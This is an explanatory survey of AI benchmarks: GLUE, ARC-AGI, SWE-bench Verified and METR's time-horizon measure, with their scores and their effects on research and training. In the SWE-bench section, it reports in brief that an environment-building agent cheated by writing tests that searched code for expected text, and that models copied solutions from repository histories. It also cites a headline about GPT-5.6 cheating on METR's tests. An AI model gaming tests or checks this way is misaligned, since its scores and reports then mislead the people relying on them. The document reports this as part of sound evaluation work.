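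Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, object to calling any such collection of tasks "general". They argue that a real test of general language understanding would choose its tasks from a theory of the skills it requires. GLUE instead used tasks that were already available. These tasks cover only English, barely test how context changes what a speaker means, and mostly consist of sorting sentences or pairs of sentences into categories. Raji and colleagues accept that a model can demonstrate knowledge transfer between these tasks, but deny that this amounts to understanding language in general. They worry that the label "general" turns an arbitrary selection of tasks into a goal for the whole field, and that companies then use the label in marketing. In January 2021, for example, Microsoft described its model's SuperGLUE score as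 a milestone "toward general AI".

GLUE's biggest omission was writing, since none of its nine tasks required a model to produce a sentence. SuperGLUE also left out such tasks because automatic scores for generated text often disagreed with human judgement. Leaving them out made both benchmarks easy and objective to score, but models got no credit for being able to write.

### The return of left-to-right models

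Left-to-right models are naturally suited to writing because they predict the next word, add it to the text and repeat. BERT can fill in blanks but is awkward to use for writing longer replies.

In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a left-to-right model with 175 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as the large BERT. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports its results on SuperGLUE without fine-tuning. Each input contained 32 worked examples of the task, followed by a new question for GPT-3 to answer. GPT-3 averaged 71.8, compared with 69.0 for a large BERT fine-tuned on 125,000 examples and 89.0 for the best fine-tuned system. It did no better than chance at deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, a kind of comparison where reading in both directions should help.

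OpenAI's researchers expected this weakness. They wrote that they had chosen left-to-right models because generating text with them is straightforward, and that a two-way model of the same size would probably do better after fine-tuning. This is strong evidence of their motive, since they were admitting a drawback of their own design. They gave up some performance on tasks like GLUE's to get a model that could attempt almost any task from a written request.

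Researchers also changed how they tested models. Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, note that for most record-breaking language models, researchers by then reported only results without fine-tuning. To see how much this mattered, they trained six combinations of architecture and prediction exercise on the same amount of text and tested them on 30 datasets. The left-to-right model that predicted the next word did best when tested straight after pretraining, but models that read their input in both directions and had learned by filling in blanks did best when all the models were first fine-tuned on a mixture of many tasks.

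The change in test procedure does not fully explain the change in architecture. Testing without fine-tuning became popular partly because large left-to-right models turned out to be capable of it, and partly because users wanted to avoid collecting labelled examples and maintaining a separate model for each job. This kind of testing also did not strictly require a left-to-right model. *Bidirectional Language Models Are Also Few-shot Learners* (2022) describes a way to get translations, with two examples or none, from mT5, which reads its input in both directions.

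Yi Tay, who co-led the Benchmark Lottery study, later gave technical reasons for the move away from BERT-style models in *What happened to BERT & T5?* A BERT-style model needs a separate output layer for each task, which became a nuisance once people wanted one model for everything. It also learns less from each text, because only the hidden words count toward its training, while a left-to-right model learns from nearly every word. Tay adds that reading in both directions seems to help less as models grow, but calls the evidence for this mostly anecdotal. The choice of design is still not fully settled. *Encoder-Decoder Gemma* (2025) describes converting Google's left-to-right Gemma 2 models into ones with a separate two-way reading stage, with the aim of getting better quality from the same amount of computation.

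GLUE therefore influenced the leading architecture only briefly. About a year and a half passed between BERT and GPT-3, although researchers kept reporting GLUE scores for longer. SuperGLUE didn't last much longer as a challenge. The Decoder's *Are we running out of AI benchmarks?* reports that systems from Google and Microsoft had passed SuperGLUE's human baseline by early 2021. It also describes a study of 1,688 vision and language benchmarks, most of which soon stopped showing progress.

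GLUE's stated aim was to encourage models that share knowledge across tasks, and that aim fared better than the architecture its tasks favoured. BERT achieved it only in part, because developers still had to fine-tune a separate copy for each task, whereas GPT-3 used one set of parameters for all of them. GLUE deserves little credit for that, because OpenAI had its own reasons to want a general model and chose a design that it expected to do worse on tests like GLUE.

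## ARC-AGI: a benchmark built to redirect research

ARC-AGI is a series of tests that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019 with a set of visual puzzles. It is unrelated to the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, which is also abbreviated as ARC. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, which the ARC Prize Foundation defines as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Chollet co-founded the foundation, which now runs the tests. GLUE's builders hoped their tasks would favour a certain kind of model, but the foundation goes further by openly aiming to change what researchers work on and paying them to do so.

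### What a puzzle asks for

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and then apply it to a new grid. In this made-up example, digits stand for colours and dots for empty squares.

```
Example 1            Example 2            Test
. 2 .      . . .     3 . .      . . .     . 5 .
. . .  ->  . . .     . . 4  ->  . . .     . 6 .  ->  ?
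1 . .      1 2 .     . . .      3 . 4     7 . .
```

The rule is that coloured squares fall. In the test grid, the 7 is already at the bottom, the 6 drops to the bottom of the middle column, and the 5 lands on top of it. Neither example has two squares in one column, so a solver that had learned only "move every colour to the bottom row" would fail on the test grid.

Real puzzles use ten colours and grids of up to 30 by 30 squares. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), solving them requires only basic ideas such as objects and simple geometry. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old puzzles shouldn't help, and its handful of examples is far too few for ordinary training. People take about 30 seconds on a puzzle from the original set, now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but combines several rules in one puzzle, and people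 need about five minutes.

### Four ways to solve the puzzles

The first contest, in 2020, offered $20,000 in prizes. The winner solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by program search. In this method, people write a library of small operations, such as rotating a grid or recolouring a shape. The computer then tries combinations of them and keeps any that turn every example input into the right output. With $m$ operations and programs of $k$ steps there are $m^k$ candidates, so 100 operations and four steps already give 100 million. Some researchers used neural networks to decide which programs to try first. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) describes one such attempt, an adaptation of an earlier system called DreamCoder. Progress was slow all the same. ARC Prize (2024) puts the best score before that year's contest at 33%. (A survey, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), says scores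 stayed below 20% until 2024, but the organisers' figure is probably the better one.)

The breakthrough in the 2024 contest, which offered over $1 million in prizes, was test-time training. Entrants kept training a neural network during the test, using the examples in the puzzles it was about to solve. They typically created more examples by rotating the grids or swapping colours. That December, ARC Prize reported that the best score had risen to 55.5%.

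A third method, the reasoning model, came from companies selling general-purpose models. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, so it can try a rule and switch to another if the first fails. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with much more computation. According to the foundation's paper, language models without this kind of reasoning still do poorly on these puzzles, however large they are.

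Refinement runs the model in a loop. The model proposes a solution, the system checks it against the examples, and the model uses the errors to try again. Jeremy Berman built an early system of this kind, which kept and varied the best candidates. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* reports that the system scored 53.6% on ARC-AGI-1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A second version, with Grok 4, reached 79.6% at about $8.42 a puzzle.

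All four methods have scores on ARC-AGI-2, so they can be roughly compared. The first score comes from *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026). Case and Danger tested their own program on the public puzzles, which are easier to study. The other three scores come from ARC Prize, including its review of the 2025 contest (ARC Prize, 2025).

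| Method | System | Year | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program search, no neural network | AlexNot | 2026 | 13.3% | $0.000035 |
| Test-time training | NVARC | 2025 | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| Long reasoning | Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Refinement | Poetiq | 2025 | 54% | $30 |

Each step up in score cost at least ten times as much as the one before, so refinement would have come first in a ranking that ignored cost but not in one with a tight budget. By November 2026 both sets of puzzles were effectively saturated. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

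### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned in the earlier ones. The foundation tested each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two finished it. There are 25 public games, which serve as a demonstration, and 110 hidden ones that are harder and deliberately different.

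The scoring rule rewards economy. If a typical successful human needs $h_l$ actions to finish level $l$ and the AI system needs $a_l$, the system's score for that level is roughly

$$S_l = \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2,$$

with a cap slightly above human level and a score of zero for unfinished levels. A system that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. The game's score is an average in which level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on.

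This rule affects what kind of exploration works well. A preview contest in 2025 ranked entrants by the number of levels they finished and used the number of actions only to break ties. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) notes that an entrant could take up to 96,000 steps in a single game. With that many steps, it made sense to map a game's possible states systematically. Under the 2026 rules, the foundation stops a run at five times the human action count, so a system has to choose informative experiments.

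Reasoning and tool use between moves don't count as actions, so a system can save actions by turning what it has seen into a small simulation of the game and testing its plans there. Many developers have done this. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold that has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything seen so far, and plan inside it. The paper reports 99% on the public games, but this is weak evidence of how the system would do on unfamiliar ones, since the foundation has published a script that gets 100% on the public set by replaying human moves.

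Unlike a puzzle solver, which is given a question to answer, a player of these games must also set its own goal. The foundation's paper calls this "a cornerstone of autonomy", and it matters more to a safety evaluator than the games' other demands. The goals are very limited, since each game's designer chose a fixed winning condition.

Memory turned out to be the most contested demand. ARC Prize's standard setup discards the model's reasoning after each move, except for the notes it chooses to write down. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% this way in July 2026. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI reran the model with two features of its own API, one that retains the hidden reasoning and one that summarises long conversations. ARC Prize replied that it leaves out company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder.

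Both sides had a point, since a company's customers would use those features, but a common setup makes it easier to tell which model is better. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score and calls the second setup the "provider adapter". The table combines ARC Prize's figures with some from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a report for the technology news site Paktechstan.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
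|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the two September runs cost about $26,000 in the standard setup and $19,000 with the adapter. With the adapter on and reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7%, so keeping a record of its earlier work helped far more than thinking harder about each move. At its highest effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected humans to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

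### Prizes, licences and cost limits

ARC Prize's stated goals for its 2026 contest were to "increase the number of AI researchers exploring new ideas", to make AGI progress open source, and to speed up the discovery of AGI. Its website has carried the appeal "New ideas still needed". The concern was that AI companies were improving results mainly by training larger models on more data, and Chollet designed the puzzles so that this would not be enough to solve them.

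The most obvious tool for redirecting research is prize money, and the 2026 contest offered $2 million. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* page lists a $700,000 prize for the first eligible system to score 100% on the games. The prize rolls over to the next year if nobody wins it. Smaller awards in June and September went to entrants who published their work before the contest ended. The main award for ARC-AGI-2 required a score of 85% on hidden puzzles.

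The rules for entrants matter as much as the prizes. Entrants must publish their solutions under a permissive licence before ARC Prize gives them their official private scores. Their solutions have no internet access during the test, so they can't call a commercial model such as GPT or Claude, and must run entirely on a few GPUs within a fixed number of hours.

These limits shaped the entries. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an open model with 176 billion parameters, far too large to run comfortably on the permitted hardware. Frieder removed some of the model's components, stored others at three bits per number, and retrained the model to recover what it had lost. The system scored 87.2% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard, running on four modest chips for twelve hours. Someone with unlimited computing would have had little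 reason to do most of that compression.

Open publication also helped entrants build on existing work. Case and Danger combined their program search with NVARC's winning entry from the year before, and the resulting system scored 31.5%, well above what either scored alone. ARC Prize (2026) reports that the second- and third-placed entries for the June award both started from a template it supplied.

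The contest attracted more teams over time, from 913 in 2020 to 1,430 in 2024, and Faisal reports 8,466 across the two competitions of 2026. ARC Prize said in a 2024 announcement that it knew of at least seven well-funded startups that had "shifted priorities" to work on ARC-AGI, and that it had heard from several large companies with internal projects. It didn't name the startups, and it had reason to stress such stories because it was seeking donations and attention. Still, few benchmarks have any evidence of this kind.

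ARC Prize has much less influence over the large AI companies, which don't need the prize money and don't publish their models. Cost limits also constrain them less. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* page says it shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, yet ARC Prize's report on Astra lists runs that cost between $17,000 and $50,000. To influence these companies, ARC Prize relies on publicity and on scores that they like to quote when they release a model.

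### Which methods came from the test

The foundation itself traces long reasoning to chain-of-thought prompting, a 2022 discovery that language models do better when they write out their steps, and not to ARC-AGI. OpenAI developed the idea internally and released it as o1. It had plenty of reason to do so, because this kind of reasoning also helps with mathematics and programming. ARC-AGI-1 was useful because it made the advance easy to see early, but that is different from steering research toward it. The foundation claims that ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark at the time that identified the advance precisely.

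The puzzles may have influenced what later reasoning models practised on. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model received grids of digits with no mention of ARC-AGI. In its reasoning it called 3 green and 6 magenta, which is ARC's colour code. ARC Prize concludes that the puzzles are well represented in the model's training data, whether by accident or on purpose. It also describes how a developer could go further and have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. The colour code shows that the model had seen ARC material, but not whether anyone at Google set out to raise the score or how much the exposure helped.

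The 2024 contest gave many teams a reason to develop test-time training, which suits a test with a new rule in every puzzle unusually well. Researchers in image recognition had already tried a form of the method by 2020. ARC Prize also says it "catalyzed" several open-source versions of refinement, which is fair for systems that people built to solve the puzzles, such as Berman's. But programmers would have arrived at the general idea anyway, since a coding agent that runs its tests and fixes the errors does much the same thing.

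The clearest products of the contest are small models and search programs that few people would have built for commercial reasons. The top paper prize in 2025 went to work on reasoning with tiny networks. In 2026 a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.7% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes another small model, which trained in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. The benchmark was only part of Vakde's motive. Vakde already considered learning from few examples the most important problem in AI, and chose ARC because it was a cheap way to work on it.

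In its ARC-AGI-3 paper, the foundation predicted "significant progress on harness innovation due to ARC-AGI-3" in 2026 (a harness is a scaffold), and this happened. NVIDIA (2026), for example, reported that its AVO agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. Such gains may not generalize well. When the foundation hired researchers to build scaffolds around three of the public games, one scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97% on a version of another game but left it at 0% on a different one. Tufa Labs, which won the June award and later the whole ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.6%, found that hand-made tools hurt its model and that the model did better writing its own code.

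The large models' rise is harder to explain. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the standard setup, and about two months later GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, both without a special scaffold. OpenAI may have trained Astra on similar games, though the hidden games differ enough from the public ones to make narrow practice less useful. It is at least as likely that Astra improved because companies were building agents for long software tasks, which also require a model to explore, keep track of what it has learned and plan. The features that raised OpenAI's scores in July were already part of a product for companies building such agents.

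ARC Prize therefore got more people to work on its problem and share their findings, but it was less successful at turning the field away from large language models. Chen's winning entry of December 2026 scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2's hidden puzzles, but Frieder's and Tufa's systems both ran on open language models, and the companies whose approach the test was meant to challenge have the highest scores.

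ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. The organization is also considering how to test recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. Safety evaluators want to know when AI systems gain this ability, but a public prize for it would give developers another reason to pursue it.

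## SWE-bench Verified: from a measure of autonomy risk to a target for coding agents

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in August 2024. OpenAI presented it as a way to measure the risk that models were becoming able to do complex work without people, whereas ARC Prize set out to redirect research. AI companies soon quoted their scores on SWE-bench Verified whenever they released a model, and some trained models on hundreds of thousands of similar problems.

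### Bug reports and hidden tests

The problems come from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), an academic benchmark built from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss shared code. Users report faults in "issues". A programmer who fixes a fault submits the new code as a "pull request", often with tests that check the fix. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the tests. At least one test also had to fail before the fix and pass afterwards. This left 2,294 problems.

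One of them comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The issue points out that Django's login code queries the database even when there is no username to look up. The programmer who fixed it added two lines that stop the function early if the username or password is missing. An AI system gets the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix, and has to change the code without seeing the tests. If $F$ is the set of tests that the human fix turned from failing to passing, and $P$ is the set that passed all along, the result for one problem is

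$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every test in } F \text{ and } P \text{ passes after the change,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The benchmark score is the average of $r$ over all problems. A system gets no credit for a partial fix or for a good fix that breaks something else.

Much of the difficulty is finding the code to change. The average repository has 438,000 lines of code, and the average human fix touches 33. Jimenez and colleagues used a search program to pick out some files, showed them to a model and asked for the whole fix in one go. Claude 2, the best model they tried, solved 1.96% of the problems, and only 4.8% even when they gave it exactly the files the human programmer had changed.

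The team hoped to influence what developers built. They wrote that the field needed realistic benchmarks to help shape the development of language models, and they released 19,000 training problems from 37 other repositories along with the test.

### How OpenAI cleaned up the problems

*Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) explains why OpenAI, which had its own tests, took an interest in SWE-bench. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous abilities, had a category called Model Autonomy. The ability to complete software tasks alone was a key part of the "Medium" risk level in that category. SWE-bench seemed a good way to measure this ability, but it underestimated what models could do. For a safety evaluator, underestimating is probably worse than overestimating, because a dangerous ability could go unnoticed.

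Some problems were nearly impossible. In one, the issue described a function that ignored one of its settings, but the hidden test required the function to give a warning with exact wording that the project's programmers had agreed on in a discussion the AI system couldn't see.

OpenAI had 93 Python developers review 1,699 of the problems. Three developers rated each one, and OpenAI discarded any problem in which at least one of them saw a serious flaw. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the problems for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject a correct solution. OpenAI removed 68.3% overall and acknowledged that this strict rule probably removed some good problems. It then chose 500 of the rest, including as many of the harder ones as it could. Most were still small jobs. The reviewers estimated that 196 would take a developer less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than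 an hour.

GPT-4o solved 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified with the best scaffold OpenAI tried, compared with 16% of the original SWE-bench. Scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, so the gain didn't come only from dropping hard problems.

### Scaffolds first, then models

Early scores depended heavily on the scaffold. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier set of 300 problems, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with a basic scaffold that retrieved relevant files, and 28.3% with a later one called CodeR. OpenAI concluded that risk assessments had to allow for scaffolds that outsiders might build after a model's release.

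*Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways to build these scaffolds. In a specialised workflow, people fix the stages in advance, such as finding the faulty code, writing a change and choosing among candidates, so the model only has to do one stage at a time. A general-purpose scaffold gives the model a command line and a file editor and lets it decide what to do next, which is more flexible but harder for the model. The SWE-bench Verified scores below come from *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025).

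| Model | Agentless (fixed stages) | SWE-agent (general) | OpenHands (general) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.8% | 23.0% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.8% | 33.6% | 53.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | 58.2% | – |

GPT-4o did far better with fixed stages than with SWE-agent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better in OpenHands than with fixed stages, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat all of these results using SWE-agent, the scaffold with which older models had done badly. Better models seem to have needed less guidance. Fixed stages and agent scaffolds both remained competitive for a while. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (Martinez and Franch, 2025) studied 178 leaderboard entries and found no single design that consistently performed best.

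By the end of 2025, the choice of scaffold could matter very little. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a Chinese company's open model, gives scores of 72% to 74% across several scaffolds. But the setup around a model still matters somewhat. Epoch AI, a research group, reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that scores rose significantly in February 2026, when it upgraded its scaffold and software environments and let models process more text.

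### A standard figure in model launches

OpenAI's version, Verified, quickly displaced the others. *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) reports that it had as many leaderboard entries as Lite by mid-November 2024, three months after its release. By September 2025, Verified had 133 entries and a top score of 76.8%, while Lite had 79 entries. Companies submitted 56% of the entries on Verified, compared with 41% on Lite. Large publicly traded companies accounted for 25 entries, up from seven.

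AI companies also put the score in their launch material. DeepSeek's report lists 73.1% for its new model, next to 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 76.2% for Gemini 3 Pro and 74.9% for GPT-5. Such small gaps meant little, partly because the companies didn't all run the same problems. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI used only 477 of them for GPT-5 and that Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, since some problems don't run reliably on every company's systems. Anthropic's 2026 launch notes for Claude Opus 4.7 still covered the benchmark, but according to *SWE Atlas* (2026), its headline figures left out problems that the model showed signs of having memorised.

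In Latent Space's podcast interview *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, OpenAI researcher Olivia Watkins called SWE-bench Verified "one of the North Star coding benchmarks". Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said that benchmarks catch on when they measure something important and models score about 20% or less, because people then have room to improve their models. Fast, automatic checking of answers also helped. Glaese oversees both Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which benefits from high scores, and the human data team, which helped build the benchmark as a safety test.

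### From test problems to training environments

The rule that scores the benchmark can also train a model. A developer takes an old pull request, restores the repository to its earlier state and lets the model attempt a fix. The tests then give a reward of 1 or 0. In reinforcement learning, the model typically makes several attempts at the same problem. If attempt $i$ earns reward $R_i$, a method like DeepSeek's gives it the value

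$$A_i = R_i - \text{mean}(R).$$

Training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in attempts with a positive value, and less likely to repeat the others. If every attempt passes or every attempt fails, all the values are zero and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore filter out problems that are too easy or too hard for it.

Building these training environments was slow at first because every old version of a program needs the right supporting software. In December 2024, Pan and colleagues released SWE-Gym, the first public collection of real GitHub problems with working environments and tests. They used SWE-bench's own scripts to extract and check problems from 11 other repositories, and the project took about 200 hours of manual work. Training an open model to imitate 491 successful attempts by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without reinforcement learning, raised its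 score on Verified from 7.0% to 20.6%.

In 2025, Yang and colleagues, including several of SWE-bench's creators, found a cheaper way to create problems. They put bugs into working code, kept the ones that made a test fail, and had a language model write the bug reports. They made about 50,000 problems this way for $1,360.

Companies went further by having AI agents build the environments. DeepSeek's agent installed the software for each problem, and DeepSeek kept the problem only if the human fix made at least one failing test pass without breaking any others, which is essentially SWE-bench's rule. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system at Alibaba that started from 33.3 million pull requests. Its agent sometimes cheated by writing a test that searched the code for the expected text instead of running it, so the team had another model look for such shortcuts.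 The table shows how the collections grew.

| Source | Date | Training problems | Score on Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | December 2024 | 2,438 | 20.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | April 2025 | about 50,000 | 40.2% |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | December 2025 | 24,667 | 73.1% |
| Chen and colleagues | February 2026 | 807,693 | 75.3% |

The last two models were much stronger to begin with and had a lot of other training, so these scores don't show how much training on these problems helped. Comparing one model before and after the training is more informative. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reports that training on such problems raised one open model's score on Verified from 22.0% to 64.0%. Other developers adopted the method too. *GLM-5* (2026) describes more than 10,000 environments in nine programming languages, all made from real issues and pull requests.

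These papers are the best evidence that the benchmark changed how developers train models. Pan and colleagues reused its code, and Chen and colleagues credit it with establishing the approach. Both teams, like Yang and colleagues, trained their models on the same type of task but kept the benchmark's own problems out of the training data.

Such practice can build broader skill. *daVinci-Env* (2026), which presents 45,320 open environments, reports gains of up to 12 points on mathematical reasoning and 5 points on science tests. But the skill may not carry over fully even to other programming languages. In DeepSeek's comparison, GPT-5 scored 74.9% on Verified and 55.3% on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has similar problems in languages other than Python. DeepSeek's own model, which had trained on several languages, scored 73.1% and 70.2%. GPT-5's gap could reflect too much practice on Python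 or memorised answers, though Multilingual may also have been harder for it.

### Memorised answers and broken tests

By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines why. OpenAI took 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems, despite the earlier clean-up. In one case, the hidden tests called a new function by a name that did not appear in the issue, so a correct solution that used another name would fail.

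That makes about 82 flawed problems out of 500. A system that had never seen the answers might therefore get stuck at around 84%, unless it guessed well. (SWE-bench's creators had put the ceiling higher, at 87% to 95%, according to Latent Space.)

Models had seen some of the answers during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning mentioned a setting that Django's programmers had added in a later version, and the hidden tests required that setting. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test what three companies' models had memorized. GPT-5.2 reproduced the Django login fix from a fragment of the issue. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from another fix word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited a problem and its solution when given only the problem's identification number. The two faults made each other worse, because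 a model that has memorized the original fix has a big advantage on tests that require details the problem doesn't state.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and wrote that further gains increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. That explains the last few points, but not the whole rise from 33%. *BenchChecker* (2026) estimates that the top ten entries would lose at most 11.8% of their score without the contaminated problems, which is about nine points for a system that scores 75%. The loss was over 20% on problems that take a person one to four hours, so memorization helped most on the tasks that matter most for measuring autonomy.

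OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Deng and Da (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, collected 1,865 problems from 41 repositories and kept some of the problems private to limit contamination. Many of the problems could take a professional hours or days. Safety organisations also moved to the test. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety says it added the test to its public dashboard partly to "ground AI safety discussions".

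OpenAI recommended the new test for less than five months. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It also estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken. If so, the top-scoring model must have passed broken problems amounting to at least a tenth of the set. Some of these had tests that were too lenient, but in others the model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found somewhat fewer unsolvable problems, between 15% and 24%.

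OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on July 8, 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. Evaluators can prevent this fairly easily. When Epoch AI runs Verified, it deletes all repository history from after the issue and blocks internet access.

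Even sound tests check only whether code works. As Glaese pointed out in the podcast, they don't show whether a project's maintainer would have accepted the change. In October 2026 the coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, which grades changes on whether a maintainer would accept them. A developer who aims for a high score on it has a reason to care whether code is clear and fits the rest of the project. SWE-bench never rewarded those qualities.

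### Would coding agents have improved anyway?

Developers probably would have built agents to fix GitHub issues even without Verified, since SWE-bench was already popular when OpenAI got involved. Martinez and Franch date the first entries from outside academia to May and June 2024, a couple of months before Verified came out. By early August, the best agents had reached 43% on SWE-bench Lite. The training method also came from the academic benchmark, whose creators had published training problems in 2023. If a test steered developers toward fixing GitHub issues, it was mostly the original SWE-bench.

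Companies had commercial reasons too. Across both leaderboards, 76 of the 212 entries were linked to publicly available products, most often coding assistants and development platforms. Martinez and Franch note that some of these assistants were not designed to repair bugs, so their makers had probably adapted them for the test. Agentless and SWE-agent were research systems designed for SWE-bench. The benchmark clearly influenced some scaffolds, but customers would have wanted agents that fix bugs anyway. GitHub also had millions of pull requests with ready-made tests, and someone looking for automatic rewards would likely have found them.

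OpenAI's own contribution was a cleaner test that developers all reported. If they had kept using the original problems, scores would probably have stalled much earlier, and developers would have had a weaker signal of whether their training was working. Verified may therefore have sped up the development of coding agents a little. It may also have kept attention on short Python repairs and away from design and long projects, though nobody has compared this with what developers would have done with a different test.

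The warning remained true despite the training, since a model that learns to fix bugs on its own is more autonomous. But OpenAI's competitors, and probably OpenAI itself, were now deliberately training an ability that OpenAI was watching as a risk. OpenAI now also works with METR, which measures the length of tasks that models can complete. Watkins said that OpenAI's autonomy tests need to move on to whether models can automate AI research, and that OpenAI probably won't release tests based on its own code. Keeping them private would make it harder for other companies to train toward them, but outsiders couldn't check the results.

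## METR's time horizon: measuring how long a task AI can complete

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a nonprofit that assesses whether AI systems could cause a catastrophe by acting on their own. In March 2025 it published a graph showing that the length of tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, had grown exponentially for six years. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the graph soon became "Exhibit A" for rapid progress in AI. METR wanted to track a risk, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. But investors use the graph too, and some people who work on AI safety think it speeds up the trend it measures.

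### From human working times to a single number

METR's tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts its estimates, each task is self-contained and a program can grade the result. For most tasks, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to finish as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. When it lacks reliable human times, it uses expert estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

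An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task, generally with the same instructions and tools as the people had. METR fits a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S, to the successes and failures. If $t$ is the human time for a task and $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon, the curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}},$$

where $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off each time the task length doubles. If $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and the model has an even chance.

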